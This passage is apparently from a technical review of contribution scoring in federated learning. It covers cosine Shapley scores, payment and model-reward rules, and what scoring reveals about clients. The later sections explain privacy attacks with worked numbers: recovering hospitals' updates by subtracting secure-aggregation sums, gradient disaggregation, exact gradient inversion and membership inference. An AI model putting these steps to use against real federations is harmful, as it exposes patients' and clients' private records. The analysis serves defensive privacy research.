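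v(S) = cos(u_S, u_N) = (u_S · u_N) / (‖u_S‖ ‖u_N‖)

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine gradient Shapley value is the ordinary Shapley value with this cosine as the utility function. If the empty coalition has a utility of zero, the clients' values add up to 1.

An exact calculation still involves every coalition, so Xu and colleagues replace client i's value φᵢ with a single cosine, ψᵢ = cos(uᵢ, u_N). For ten clients, the server then computes ten cosines instead of about a thousand. They prove that

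φᵢ − Lᵢψᵢ ≤ IΓ²

if every rescaled update has length Γ and its inner product with u_N is at least 1/I in absolute value. Lᵢ is a scaling factor. The proof in Xu and colleagues' appendix also assumes that the updates in a coalition do not nearly cancel out. For the factors Lᵢ to disappear when the server rescales the scores, they must be about the same for all clients.

Xu and colleagues point out that the bound shrinks with the square of Γ, but I must grow as Γ shrinks. Since u_N is a weighted average of vectors of length Γ, its inner product with any client's update is at most Γ². I is therefore at least 1/Γ², which makes the bound at least 1, the sum of all the clients' values. The theorem therefore gives little information about how accurate any one score is.

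Xu and colleagues also tested the approximation on random vectors, where it was faster and more accurate than sampling the orders in which clients join. However, random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, which makes the clients almost interchangeable, so real updates are likely to be a harder test.

This method needs no test set, but the server must still receive each client's update separately to rescale it and compute its cosine similarity. The method therefore conflicts with secure aggregation, just as the methods that rebuild coalition models do.

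### Sparser updates as a reward

Xu and colleagues use the scores to decide how much of the combined update each client may download. The server keeps a moving average rᵢ of each client's cosine, rescaled so that the averages add up to 1. Out of the D numbers in the combined update, client i receives the qᵢ largest in absolute value, where

qᵢ = D × tanh(βrᵢ) / maxⱼ tanh(βrⱼ), rounded down,

and the server sets the rest to zero. The client with the highest score receives the complete update. The parameter β, which Xu and colleagues call the degree of altruism, controls how much the others receive. If the best client has an average of 0.3 and another has 0.1, the second receives 34% of the numbers at β = 1, 37% at β = 2 and 77% at β = 10. Over the range from 1 to 2 that Xu and colleagues tested, β therefore makes little difference in this example.

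In one experiment, five clients each had 600 MNIST images, and three of the clients had some randomly corrupted labels. The table shows averages over training with β = 1.

| Corrupted labels | Cosine score | Share of the update set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.342 | 1.1% |
| None | 0.331 | 3.5% |
| 20% | 0.194 | 34.9% |
| 40% | 0.088 | 67.6% |
| 60% | 0.043 | 83.0% |

The clients with more corrupted labels also ended up with models further from the server's and with higher training loss. A second theorem gives conditions under which a client with a higher score gets a model with lower loss. Its assumptions include that the loss is "L-smooth" and "μ-strongly convex" with L ≤ μ. Together, these conditions require the loss to curve equally in every direction, like a round bowl. A neural network's loss does not have this shape, so the support for the reward rule comes from experiments.

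The main experiments covered two image datasets and two text datasets with five to twenty clients. Xu and colleagues measured fairness as the correlation between the accuracy each client achieved alone and the accuracy of its final model, multiplied by 100. Their method always scored above 80 in these experiments, but in additional tests with five clients on MNIST it fell to −34 in one setting with β = 2. Its main advantage was speed; with ten clients on MNIST, scoring took about five seconds, compared with more than three hours for a Shapley value based on validation accuracy. The Shapley method was fairer by this measure in three of the six main MNIST settings.

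The measure gives higher scores to clients whose own models perform well. A hospital with data on only one rare disease may train a poor model alone but still add more to the shared model than any other client.

### Rare data and the direction of the majority

Suppose five hospitals train a model with two parameters, the first for a common disease and the second for a rare one. Four hospitals have only common cases and send the update (1, 0). The fifth has only rare cases and sends (0, 1). With equal weights, the combined update points in the direction (4, 1). The cosine similarity to this combined update is 4/√17 = 0.97 for each of the first four hospitals and 1/√17 = 0.24 for the fifth. When the server rescales these scores to add up to 1, the fifth hospital receives 6% and each of the others 24%. The approximation does not cause the fifth hospital's low share, since the exact cosine gradient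 Shapley value would give it even less, about 4%.

Now suppose that a test set gives both diseases equal weight, and that any one of the first four hospitals has enough data to teach the model about the common disease. With test accuracy as the utility, the Shapley value would give the fifth hospital 50% of the credit and each of the others 12.5%. Leave-one-out would give the fifth all the credit, because removing any one of the other four would not lower accuracy.

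In Xu and colleagues' method, the moving averages also determine the clients' weights in the next combined update. If the hospitals kept sending the same updates, the fifth hospital's weight would shrink towards zero, and the model would learn less and less about the rare disease.

Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026), in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, tested federations in which some clients had image classes that were rare elsewhere. With the cosine method, accuracy on the rare classes was 0% on both FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and CIFAR-10. With equal weights for all clients, it was 82% on FashionMNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10. These figures reflect the whole training method, so they do not isolate the effect of the score.

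In a second test, Ukaye and colleagues used the scores to detect a free-rider, a client that adds little because the others already have many examples of its few classes. They measured detection on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, the cosine score achieved 0.96 when no client had rare classes. When a client with rare classes took part, the result fell to 0.08, which means that the free-rider usually scored higher than the useful clients.

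Pan and colleagues keep the cosine score and the sparse reward but add a measure of diversity to the score. For graph data, diversity is the share of the federation's structural patterns that appear in a client's graphs. This can help clients with unusual data, but it also rewards variety that doesn't improve the model.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues raise two further objections. Cosine similarity ignores the size of an update, so the updates (1, 0) and (100, 0) receive the same score even though they change the model by very different amounts. The combined update may include poor or malicious updates, which makes it an unreliable standard for comparison.

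The cosine score works better when most clients are honest and the bad ones clearly push the model in the wrong direction. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) found that a score comparing gradient directions consistently gave the lowest rank to a client that reversed its gradients. Results for ordinary differences in data quality are mixed. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues compared cosine scores with the accuracy each client achieved alone in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026). The correlation ranged from 0.74 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10 with unevenly distributed data, but from −0.07 to 0.56 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, and was only 0.12 on FEMNIST.

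The cosine score may agree even less with Shapley values. In Jaramillo Velez and colleagues' comparison with nine clients, its rank correlation with multi-round Shapley values was between 0.002 and 0.211, while leave-one-out's was between 0.546 and 0.821. However, their formula for the cosine score compares complete models instead of updates. All the models in a round start from the same point, so their cosines may all be close to 1, which could explain some of the disagreement.

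## Turning scores into payments and model rewards

After scoring its clients, a federation must decide what each one receives, which can be money or a model. These rewards need different rules because paying one client more leaves less money for the others, while a server can easily copy a model for every client.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The simplest rule for money divides a budget B in proportion to the scores:

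payment to client i = B × φᵢ / Σⱼ φⱼ

In the three-hospital game, the Shapley values are 33.67, 23.67 and 8.67, which add up to 66. If a $10,000 budget is split in proportion to these values, hospital A receives $5,101, B receives $3,586 and C receives $1,313.

Negative scores cause problems. Suppose C's records have so many wrong labels that the scores are 40, 30 and −10. The formula pays A $6,667 and B $5,000, and charges C $1,667. The payments become absurdly large when the scores nearly cancel out. With scores of 30, 20 and −49, A would be owed $300,000 from a budget of $10,000.

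One remedy is to set negative scores to zero, as *SI-ChainFL* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does in a system for forecasting rail passenger numbers. With scores of 40, 30 and −10, A would receive $5,714, B $4,286 and C nothing. Another remedy is to subtract the lowest score from every score. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) does this and then squares the results, so that one strong participant earns more than several weak ones. In the original three-hospital game, subtracting and squaring would pay A $7,353, B $2,647 and C nothing, even though C improves every coalition it joins.

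Multiplying all scores by the same number leaves the split unchanged, but other changes of scale alter it. The utilities in the three-hospital game are measured from a baseline model. Suppose that model has 30% accuracy, and the federation instead uses raw accuracy as the utility but still assigns zero to the empty coalition. Whichever hospital joins first now gets credit for the extra 30 points. Each hospital comes first in a third of the orders, so every Shapley value rises by 10 points. C's payment goes from $1,313 to $1,944, although no hospital's data has changed.

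The payment schedule also affects how much clients earn for each point of accuracy they add. If the federation pays out $5,000 per round, and accuracy rises by 60 points in the first round and 6 in the second, clients earn ten times as much per point in the second round.

### Payments from noisy scores

Even with a fixed formula, payments can depend heavily on technical choices. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, ran more than 20,000 federations of three or five clients, using eight rules for combining updates. They computed Shapley values each round from rebuilt models. Changing only the rule shifted some clients' shares by as much as half of the total reward, or $5,000 in the example above.

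Geimer and his co-authors also compared the scores with a split by dataset size. Under federated averaging, the largest error for any client averaged 5 to 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset and settings. When clients held very different amounts of data, the scores were much closer to this benchmark than an equal split was. When the amounts were nearly equal, an equal split was closer than the scores under any of the eight rules. Dataset size is a poor measure of contribution, but the shifts in scores between rules do not depend on it.

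*FedRandom* points out that clients may each push for the scoring rule that pays them most, or refuse to join. It treats the scores under different rules as noisy measurements of one underlying contribution and averages them. Averaging helps if the rules' errors are largely independent, but it cannot remove an error they all share.

### Why a copyable model changes the problem

Many clients join a federation for the model rather than for money. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds that there may be no revenue to distribute, and that clients with valuable data may be unable to pay for a model.

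If every client receives the best model, the rewards are worth far more in total than that one model. In the three-hospital game, three copies would be worth 198 points instead of 66. The server then has no fixed total to divide, and a client with poor data receives as much as one with excellent data. To reward clients unequally, the server has to give some of them a worse model than it could. This kind of fairness may mean that a hospital's patients receive less accurate diagnoses even though a better model exists.

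Sim and colleagues developed a formal rule for this trade-off. Their setting is not federated, because a trusted central party pools the raw data, but the rule can use Shapley values from any source. They measure the value of a coalition's data by information gain:

v(S) = H(θ) − H(θ | D_S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(θ) is the uncertainty about the model's parameters θ before training, and H(θ | D_S) is the uncertainty that remains after training on the coalition's data D_S. Using entropy avoids the need for a shared test set.

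Information gain in the Bayesian regression models that Sim and colleagues used, once the model's settings are fixed, depends on the inputs and the assumed noise but not on the recorded outcomes. A hospital with wrong outcomes could therefore score as well as one with correct outcomes. Sim and colleagues assume that the parties are honest.

### Trading fairness for better models

Sim and colleagues require that no client receives a model worth more than the one trained on all the data, and that at least one client receives that model. Each client should also receive a model at least as good as the one it could train alone, which is called individual rationality. Their fairness conditions include the symmetry and null player axioms, and two further conditions under which a client with larger marginal contributions receives a better model.

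If φᵢ is client i's Shapley value, the value of its reward is

rᵢ = k × φᵢ^ρ

where ρ is between 0 and 1. The constant k is v(N)/φ*^ρ, where φ* is the highest Shapley value, so the client with the highest score always receives the best model. At ρ = 1, rewards are proportional to Shapley values. At ρ = 0, every client with a positive score receives the best model.

Proportional rewards can leave a client worse off than if it had stayed out. In Sim and colleagues' example, one party's data is worth 7, the other's is worth 5, and together they are worth 8. The first party adds 7 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 5. The second party adds 5 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 3. The first party receives the full model, worth 8, and the second receives a model worth 8 × 3/5 = 4.8, less than the 5 it already had.

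Lowering ρ solves this. The second party's reward reaches 5 at ρ = 0.92, 6.2 at ρ = 0.5 and 8 at ρ = 0, while the first party's reward stays at 8.

The table applies the same rule to the three-hospital game, with accuracy in place of information gain.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Reward at ρ = 1 | 66 | 46.4 | 17.0 |
| Reward at ρ = 0.5 | 66 | 55.3 | 33.5 |
| Reward at ρ = 0 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

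Here every hospital gains even at ρ = 1. B would prefer to leave with A, since the two of them could reach 60, but A already has 66 and would lose by leaving. Sim and colleagues call an arrangement stable if every possible breakaway group has at least one member who would not gain by leaving. In some games, stability requires a lower ρ than individual rationality does.

Lowering ρ improves the other clients' models and leaves the best client's model unchanged. This does not hurt the best client when the clients are hospitals serving different regions. If they are competing banks, however, the strongest bank loses when a rival gets a better model, so it may insist on a high ρ.

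The server also has to produce a model of exactly the right quality. Sim and colleagues add random noise to the outcomes in the other parties' data and adjust its variance until the information gain equals rᵢ. They add no noise to the client's own data, so that the client cannot improve its reward by training on that data again. However much noise is added, the reward is worth at least as much as the client's own data, so this method could not produce the reward of 4.8 in the two-party example. In federated learning, a server can instead withhold part of the combined update, as Xu and colleagues do with sparse-gradient rewards.

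Sim and colleagues tested the scheme on synthetic data, diabetes records and Californian house prices, mostly with three clients. A higher information gain usually led to better predictions, but in the diabetes and housing experiments, about 15% of the models given as rewards predicted worse than a model trained on the client's own data. The guarantee that no client loses covers information gain but not accuracy.

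### Ratios instead of differences

Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, keep this reward rule but change the score. They replace the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) with the relative improvement

v(S ∪ {i}) / v(S) − 1

and average it over all joining orders. If v(S) is zero, they count the improvement as zero, so a client gets no credit for joining first.

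They argue that doubling a weak model's accuracy from 10% to 20% can matter more than raising a strong model's from 90% to 92%. They also state that the ordinary Shapley value would reward the second improvement more, but it would reward the first more, since 10 points is a larger gain than 2. Measuring improvement as a ratio would favor the first even more.

In the three-hospital game, Filter and colleagues' score hurts clients with fewer resources, although they also expect it to help such clients. The ratio-based values are 1.05, 0.69 and 0.13, so at ρ = 1 the hospitals receive models worth 66, 43.4 and 8.2. C gets less than half of what it would under the ordinary Shapley value, and less than the 10 points it achieves alone. Large clients benefit because only they can multiply a weak coalition's accuracy several times over.

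Filter and colleagues report the reverse pattern in a simulation with seven agents, where the weaker agents did better under the ratio-based score. But at ρ = 1, their published formula gives the weakest of those agents a reward of about 0.7, compared with about 1.2 under the ordinary Shapley value.

Their more important result is theoretical. They show that the ratio-based value also meets a slightly weaker version of Sim and colleagues' fairness conditions for model rewards, so these conditions do not single out the Shapley value. Sim and colleagues' own theorem already suggests this, since every ρ above 0 and up to 1 satisfies their conditions, but different choices of ρ lead to different rewards.

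### Rewards for sharing only predictions

Clients can also cooperate without sending updates. In Hu, Xu and colleagues' *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (2026), each client keeps its model and sends a trusted host only its predictions on a public dataset. The host combines these predictions into a weighted average for each input, then sends clients some of the combined predictions to use as extra training labels.

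A client's contribution φᵢ is its average weight across the public inputs. The value of a coalition is the sum of its members' weights, so each client's Shapley value is its own weight and the host needs no coalition models.

Suppose three clients have average weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on 10,000 public inputs. Under the basic rule, they receive 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 combined predictions. A scaled version gives the top contributor all 10,000 and the others 6,000 and 4,000.

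Clients can also buy predictions. If client i pays pᵢ, it receives an additional share of pᵢ/(1 − φᵢ) of the predictions, and the host divides the payment among the other clients in proportion to their contributions. If money is measured so that the full set of predictions is worth 1, the third client can pay 0.08 for another 0.08/0.8 = 0.1 of the set, or 1,000 predictions. The first client receives 0.05 of the payment and the second 0.03. A client with poor data but a large budget can therefore obtain a good model while compensating the clients who contributed to it.

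The scores are meaningful only if the weights are. If the host weights all models equally, they all earn the same, however bad some of them are. Hu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of the combined predictions, but the limit does not show that a client with a higher weight reduces the error more. They report that no client ended up worse off in practice, although their extended abstract gives no experimental figures.

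### Is Shapley fairness the right standard?

Pejo states the usual defence of the Shapley value, which is that no other rule satisfies its axioms, so any other rule gives up some game-theoretic fairness. He notes that this includes approximations, so the defence supports the exact value more than the estimates federations actually use. The defence also assumes that the utility function captures everything that matters. Finally, the usual axioms of Shapley's theorem include efficiency, which is unnecessary when the reward is a model, because models can be copied.

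The Shapley value doesn't account for clients' costs. If hospital C spends $2,000 labelling its records and receives $1,313, it is worse off unless the model is worth at least $687 to it. The Shapley value also doesn't account for need. A small rural hospital may have the weakest data and the most to gain from a good model, but a proportional rule gives it the worst model.

The choice of utility can also leave out patients. Pandl, Leiser and colleagues warn in *Reward Systems for Trustworthy Medical Federated Learning* that bias in medical models can lead to unfair treatment of subgroups. If the utility is overall accuracy, a client earns little for improving predictions for a small subgroup. A federation can partly correct this by changing the utility, but accounting for costs and needs requires a different rule.

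*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* accounts for effort directly. Clients answer the same questions, such as how to label images in a public set, and earn 1 when they agree with a randomly chosen peer. They lose 1 when their answer to one question matches the peer's answer to a different question. Suppose there are two equally common labels and each client is right 90% of the time. Two clients agree on the same image 82% of the time and match on different images 50% of the time, so honest work earns 0.32 per question on average. A client that always gives the same answer earns nothing on average. The method pays for informative work rather than for improving the model, so a client whose data duplicates everyone else's can earn as much as one with unique records.

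Another possible goal is to keep the federation together. *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem* (2026) proposes using the least core, which builds on an older idea called the core. A division is in the core if no group of clients receives less than it could achieve by itself. The three-hospital game has no such division, because the hospitals would need 40 + 30 + 10 = 80 points and there are only 66. The least core minimizes the largest shortfall of any group. It gives the hospitals 33, 23 and 10 points, which would mean payments of $5,000, $3,485 and $1,515. The largest shortfall is 7 points, compared with 7.67 under the Shapley value. In this game, the choice between the least core and the Shapley value matters much less than the choice of baseline did.

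### Systems in use

Some federations already use contribution scores outside experiments. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contribution-Aware Federated Learning for Smart Healthcare*, describe a system that Yidu Cloud, a Chinese health technology company, has run since March 2021. By the time of the paper, it had served eight medical institutions. The system uses GTG-Shapley to score the institutions and to find the group whose combined updates give the best model. It then sends that model out for further training. Average accuracy was 2.62% higher than with the company's previous system.

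Liu's slides on this system, *CAreFL*, give the example of a drug company that wants to compensate hospitals for helping to train a model. The scores would determine each hospital's share. Neither the slides nor the paper's abstract reports that any hospital was paid this way.

Lidin and colleagues paid participants in tokens that have a market value. Their system, Gauntlet, runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that issues the tokens as rewards for machine learning work. Anyone could join without approval, and over 20,000 rounds the participants trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. It performed about as well on three benchmarks as a model trained centrally for the same number of steps.

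Instead of computing Shapley values, a Gauntlet validator added a scaled-down copy of one participant's update to the current model and measured how much the loss fell on a random sample of training data. This is roughly the marginal contribution of a participant that joins first. Because the results varied greatly from step to step, the validator used them only to rank the five participants it tested in each round, and built a skill rating from these rankings. To discourage copying, it also assigned each participant its own data and checked whether the update worked better on that data than on other data.

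Gauntlet's participants trained on public web text, so they were mainly selling computing power. Gauntlet shows that an open network can pay people by measured contribution, but not whether organisations would accept such payments for private data.

Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) report in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that an earlier Bittensor project's winner-takes-all payments encouraged participants to hoard their models. They designed a replacement to pay in proportion to marginal utility.

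Other blockchain systems are less mature. *FedToken* (2022) proposes tokens that reflect how much a client's parameters improve the combined model. Zhao and colleagues tested their rail system only in experiments. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a decentralised training network whose reward software has been built and tested, but not yet run on a public network with participants who might try to cheat.

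### What rewards show to clients and observers

A client that receives $1,313 from a known budget of $10,000 can tell that it has about 13% of the total score. If it also knows that the total score is 66, it can work out its own Shapley value. It does not learn how the other two hospitals split the rest unless it can see their payments.

Rewards on a blockchain are often visible to other participants. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) describes systems where every participant holds a copy of the ledger of updates and rewards. Gauntlet regularly posts each participant's normalised score to a public blockchain, along with the keys for reading its updates. In Zhao and colleagues' system, each new block contains the updated model and a list of the clients whose updates it includes, so readers can also see which clients were left out. Regular payments reveal more than a single payment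 at the end, because they show how a client's score changes during training.

Model rewards are less visible to outsiders, but the recipient can test its model. Under Sim and colleagues' rule, a client that knows ρ and the value of the best model can calculate its score relative to the top client's:

φᵢ/φ* = (rᵢ/v(N))^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 0, all the models are the same, so they reveal nothing about relative scores. With sparse-gradient rewards, a client can estimate its standing by counting how many entries of the update it received. Under Hu and colleagues' basic rule, counting gives an exact value. For example, a client that pays nothing and receives 2,000 of 10,000 predictions knows that its average weight is 0.2.

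## What clients must disclose and what it reveals

Depending on the scoring method, clients must disclose anything from a single number to updates from many extra training runs. The table compares the main methods, including some that hide individual updates. One of these is SecSV, an encrypted protocol by Zheng and colleagues. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) describes several others. Clients can score themselves, or the server can compare either the model's progress in rounds with different participants (Quality Inference) or the combined updates of overlapping groups.

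| Method | Who computes the score | What each client discloses | Test data | Can secure aggregation stay on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by dataset size | Server | Number of records | None | Yes |
| Retraining coalitions | Server | Updates from many extra training runs, some with no other client | Shared set | No |
| Rebuilt coalition models, including GTG-Shapley | Server | Separate updates, number of records, identity across rounds | Shared set | No |
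| Leave-one-out | Server | Separate updates, or sums that omit one client | Shared set | No |
| Cosine gradient Shapley value | Server | Separate updates, identity across rounds | None | No |
| Ripple Shapley | Clients and server | Separate updates, a score for each record, a summary of curvature | Validation examples | No |
| Sharing only predictions | Trusted host | Predictions on public inputs | None | Not needed, as there are no updates |
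| Self-evaluation | Each client | A score it measures itself | Its own | Yes |
| Quality Inference | Server | The rounds in which it took part | Shared set | Yes |
| Overlapping groups | Server | Its update as part of several sums | Shared set | Yes, within each group |
| SecSV | Two servers | Encrypted models and concealed test data | Clients' own | Encryption takes its place |

Xhemrishi and colleagues point out that researchers have largely overlooked the privacy risk of scoring clients from their individual updates.

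### Recovering an update by subtraction

Secure aggregation hides a client's update as long as the server receives only one sum. Suppose again that hospitals A, B and C hold 500, 300 and 200 records, and that their updates to one parameter are +0.4, +0.1 and −0.2. Each hospital multiplies its update by its number of records, so the protocol adds 200, 30 and −40. The server receives 190, divides it by 1,000 records and raises the parameter by 0.19. Many other combinations of updates would give the same sum.

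To measure C's contribution, the server also needs a model without C. If it runs the protocol again with the same updates from only A and B, it receives 230. The difference is 190 − 230 = −40, and dividing this by C's 200 records gives −0.2, which is exactly C's update for this parameter. The same calculation works for every other parameter. The server can recover C's update even though the cryptography works correctly and each run reveals only a sum.

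A rule against sums with only one client would not stop the server from finding each client's share. The sums for the three pairs are 230 for A and B, 160 for A and C, and −10 for B and C. Adding the two sums that include A, subtracting the third and halving the result gives A's share, (230 + 160 + 10)/2 = 200. The server can find the other two shares in the same way.

In general, let U be a table with one client's update in each row, and let P be a table of zeros and ones that shows which clients belong to each coalition. The server observes

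G = PU.

If P has n linearly independent rows, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others, the server can solve these equations for all n updates. With ten clients, ten suitable sums are enough to reveal every update.

Sampling coalitions may not improve privacy. A single joining order produces the sums for A, for A and B, and for A, B and C. The first sum is A's update, and subtracting each sum from the next reveals B's and C's. Leave-one-out has the same problem, because the n sums that each omit one client are linearly independent.

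Retraining makes the subtraction less exact because clients compute new updates in each run. But every run starts from the same initial model, so if clients process their records in the same order each time, their first-round updates are identical across runs and the subtraction is exact for that round.

The server learns the updates from the coalition models themselves, so a protocol could in principle prevent this by revealing only the models' accuracy. Xhemrishi and colleagues instead choose groups so that the server cannot isolate any client's update by combining the sums from one round. In their example, five clients form the groups {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5}. These three sums expose nobody, but if the server also learned the sum for all five clients, it could add the sums for {1, 3, 4} and {2, 4, 5}, subtract the total and obtain client 4's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues also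 warn that privacy may weaken late in training, when a client's models from consecutive rounds are nearly identical and the server can combine sums from different rounds.

### Separating updates with participation records

Ordinary training can also give the server sums for different groups, because a different set of phones takes part in each round. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) used these sums to undo secure aggregation. Each row of the matrix P represents a round, and the server does not know which clients took part in it. The server has only usage statistics, for example that a phone trained three times in rounds 1 to 5 and twice in rounds 6 to 10.

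Each client's participation is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per round. Across rounds, the sums for any parameter form a weighted combination of these lists. The server searches for lists that fit the observed sums and match the usage statistics, then solves for the individual updates. If the devices record exactly when they trained, the server can skip the search and use a simple regression.

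With simulated updates, the attack worked for up to 1,024 clients when about a tenth of them took part in each round and the server knew how many of every ten rounds each client had joined. In most of their experiments, Lam and colleagues assumed that the server keeps the shared model fixed across rounds, which an honest-but-curious server would not do. When they tested federated averaging with 100 clients, where each client's update varied from round to round, the server still recovered the complete participation table in most settings.

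The attack fails if every client takes part in every round, as is common in cross-silo federated learning, because all rows of P are then identical. Coalition scoring removes this protection because the server then has sums for different groups and the exact membership of each group.

Lam and colleagues also measured how much an intact sum protects images, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when a reconstruction is closer to the original. With one image per client, the ratio was 36.5 decibels for images reconstructed from a single client's gradient, 18.8 for a sum over two clients, 13.9 for four and 6.1 for 32. Secure aggregation therefore protects individual images much better in a large group than in a federation of two or three hospitals.

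### From an update to training records

A server with a client's separate update can try to reconstruct the records behind it. *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (2021) credits Deep Leakage from Gradients, an attack published in 2019, with first showing that this was possible. In that attack, the server adjusts dummy records until their gradient matches the client's. Later versions usually also favour plausible records. They look for the records x′ that minimise

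d(∇L(x′, y′), g) + αR(x′),

where g is the observed gradient, y′ are the assumed labels and d is the distance between the two gradients. R is a penalty for implausible records, such as images in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and α sets its weight. Other versions search only among images that a generative model can produce. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* lists diffusion models among the recent choices.

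With some networks, the server can recover a record exactly from the gradients. Suppose the first layer is fully connected, so every neuron receives all the input features, and each neuron activates only when its input is above a threshold. If just one record x activates a neuron, the gradient of that neuron's weights is c × x and the gradient of its bias is c, for some number c. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x. For example, if a patient's two scaled measurements are 0.6 and 0.8 and c is −0.5, the server receives −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5. It can divide the first two numbers by the third to recover both measurements.

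This fails when several records activate the same neuron, because the server sees only their sum. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, overcame this by subtracting the records already recovered. Suppose a second neuron responds to the patient above and to one other, with weight gradients of 0.14 and 0.20 and a bias gradient of 0.3. The server has a copy of the model, so it can calculate that the first patient accounts for 0.12, 0.16 and 0.2 of these. This leaves 0.02, 0.04 and 0.1, so the second patient's measurements are 0.2 and 0.4. Each recovered record can make others recoverable. The server also needs a record's label to calculate its share, and it finds the label by trying each class until the numbers match.

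The table shows the percentage of records that an honest-but-curious server recovered exactly at each batch size. HARUS contains smartphone sensor measurements, and the other datasets contain images.

| Dataset | 64 records | 128 records | 256 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
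| MNIST | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The attack recovered unusual records first, because they activate neurons that few other records activate. It requires a fully connected first layer and an update from a single training step. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested it on a network with random initial weights, so the results apply mainly to the start of training. Image models usually begin with a different kind of layer, but a hospital or bank training a simple neural network on tables of records may well use a fully connected one.

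### Larger batches and several local steps

In federated averaging, a client takes many local steps, computing each gradient from a slightly different model, and the server sees only the total change. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, tested how much this hinders reconstruction. They measured the perceived difference between the original and reconstructed images, and regarded anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. With four CIFAR-10 images, the difference was 0.02 after one local step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. An attack using a generative model still worked after two steps but failed after four.

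The experiments used at most ten local training steps. A hospital with 20,000 records that uses batches of 64 and goes through its data five times would take more than 1,500 steps before sending its update.

The attacks performed well on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, but less well on larger images and batches. They also worked mainly early in training, and for one network the reconstructions were no longer useful after about 15 of 100 rounds. Even a recognisable image could lack the sensitive detail, as when the attack reproduced the outline of a clock but not the time it showed.

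Du and colleagues conclude that gradient inversion is a limited threat in practice and easy to defend against. In one experiment, clients stopped the attacks by sending each number in the update with only two bits, which reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. However, when judging such defences, they treated an accuracy loss of up to 30% as acceptable, and few hospitals would accept that much. They also did not test exact methods, which they wrote would let an honest-but-curious server reconstruct only a single image from a shallow model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi have since exceeded that limit.

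*Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came to the opposite conclusion and reported high-quality reconstructions in realistic settings. *NL-SME* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also improved attacks on updates with several local steps. It approximates the total change using gradients at two nearby versions of the model, rather than simulating the client's training. The attack adjusts these versions together with the dummy images. On CIFAR-100, this improved the average signal-to-noise ratio by 4.65 decibels over an earlier method, or roughly a two-thirds reduction in squared pixel error.

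Xia and colleagues assume that the server knows the labels, the number of records, the batch size and the learning rate. Du and colleagues think such training details are hard for a server to obtain. This may be true of a large network of phones, but a few hospitals could easily agree on the settings in advance and tell the server. Some details may not need to be exact. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) found that moderately overestimating the batch size generally did not harm its reconstructions.

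A client that sends the gradient of a single small batch is at serious risk of having its data reconstructed. Reconstruction remains much less certain after hundreds of local steps, but extra steps do not guarantee protection, and some other attacks do not require the server to reconstruct anything.

A malicious server can also change the model before sending it to clients. *ARES* (2026) describes an earlier attack, LOKI, in which the server gives each client a differently configured model so that the clients' gradients do not mix in the sum. This can defeat secure aggregation without any coalition scoring. Clients can protect themselves somewhat by inspecting the model before training it. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes statistical checks for suspicious parameters and argues that, with such checks, these attacks are not a serious threat to practical systems.

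### Membership inference from updates

To test whether a particular patient was in a hospital's data, the server needs the patient's record and the hospital's updates. It can build a model from each update and track how the model's error on that record changes over training. *United We Defend* (2026) evaluates several attacks of this kind. FTA measures how quickly the model's confidence or error changes from round to round. FedMIA also uses the other clients' models to estimate the result expected if the record were not in the hospital's data, then tests whether the hospital's actual result differs.

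FedMIA compares clients' models to infer whether a record was in one client's data. If hospital A's model predicts a patient's diagnosis much more confidently than the models of hospitals B and C do, the patient's record was probably in A's data. This comparison needs a separate update from every client, which most scoring methods collect.

Another client can attempt membership inference using only the shared model. *A Unified Defense Framework Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers clients that watch the model change from round to round, and malicious clients that tamper with training to make members easier to recognise. In one defence, the server estimates how much each local model contributes and gives less weight to suspicious ones. This limits what a malicious client can do, but the server has to evaluate the local models individually,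 which can expose clients to the server.

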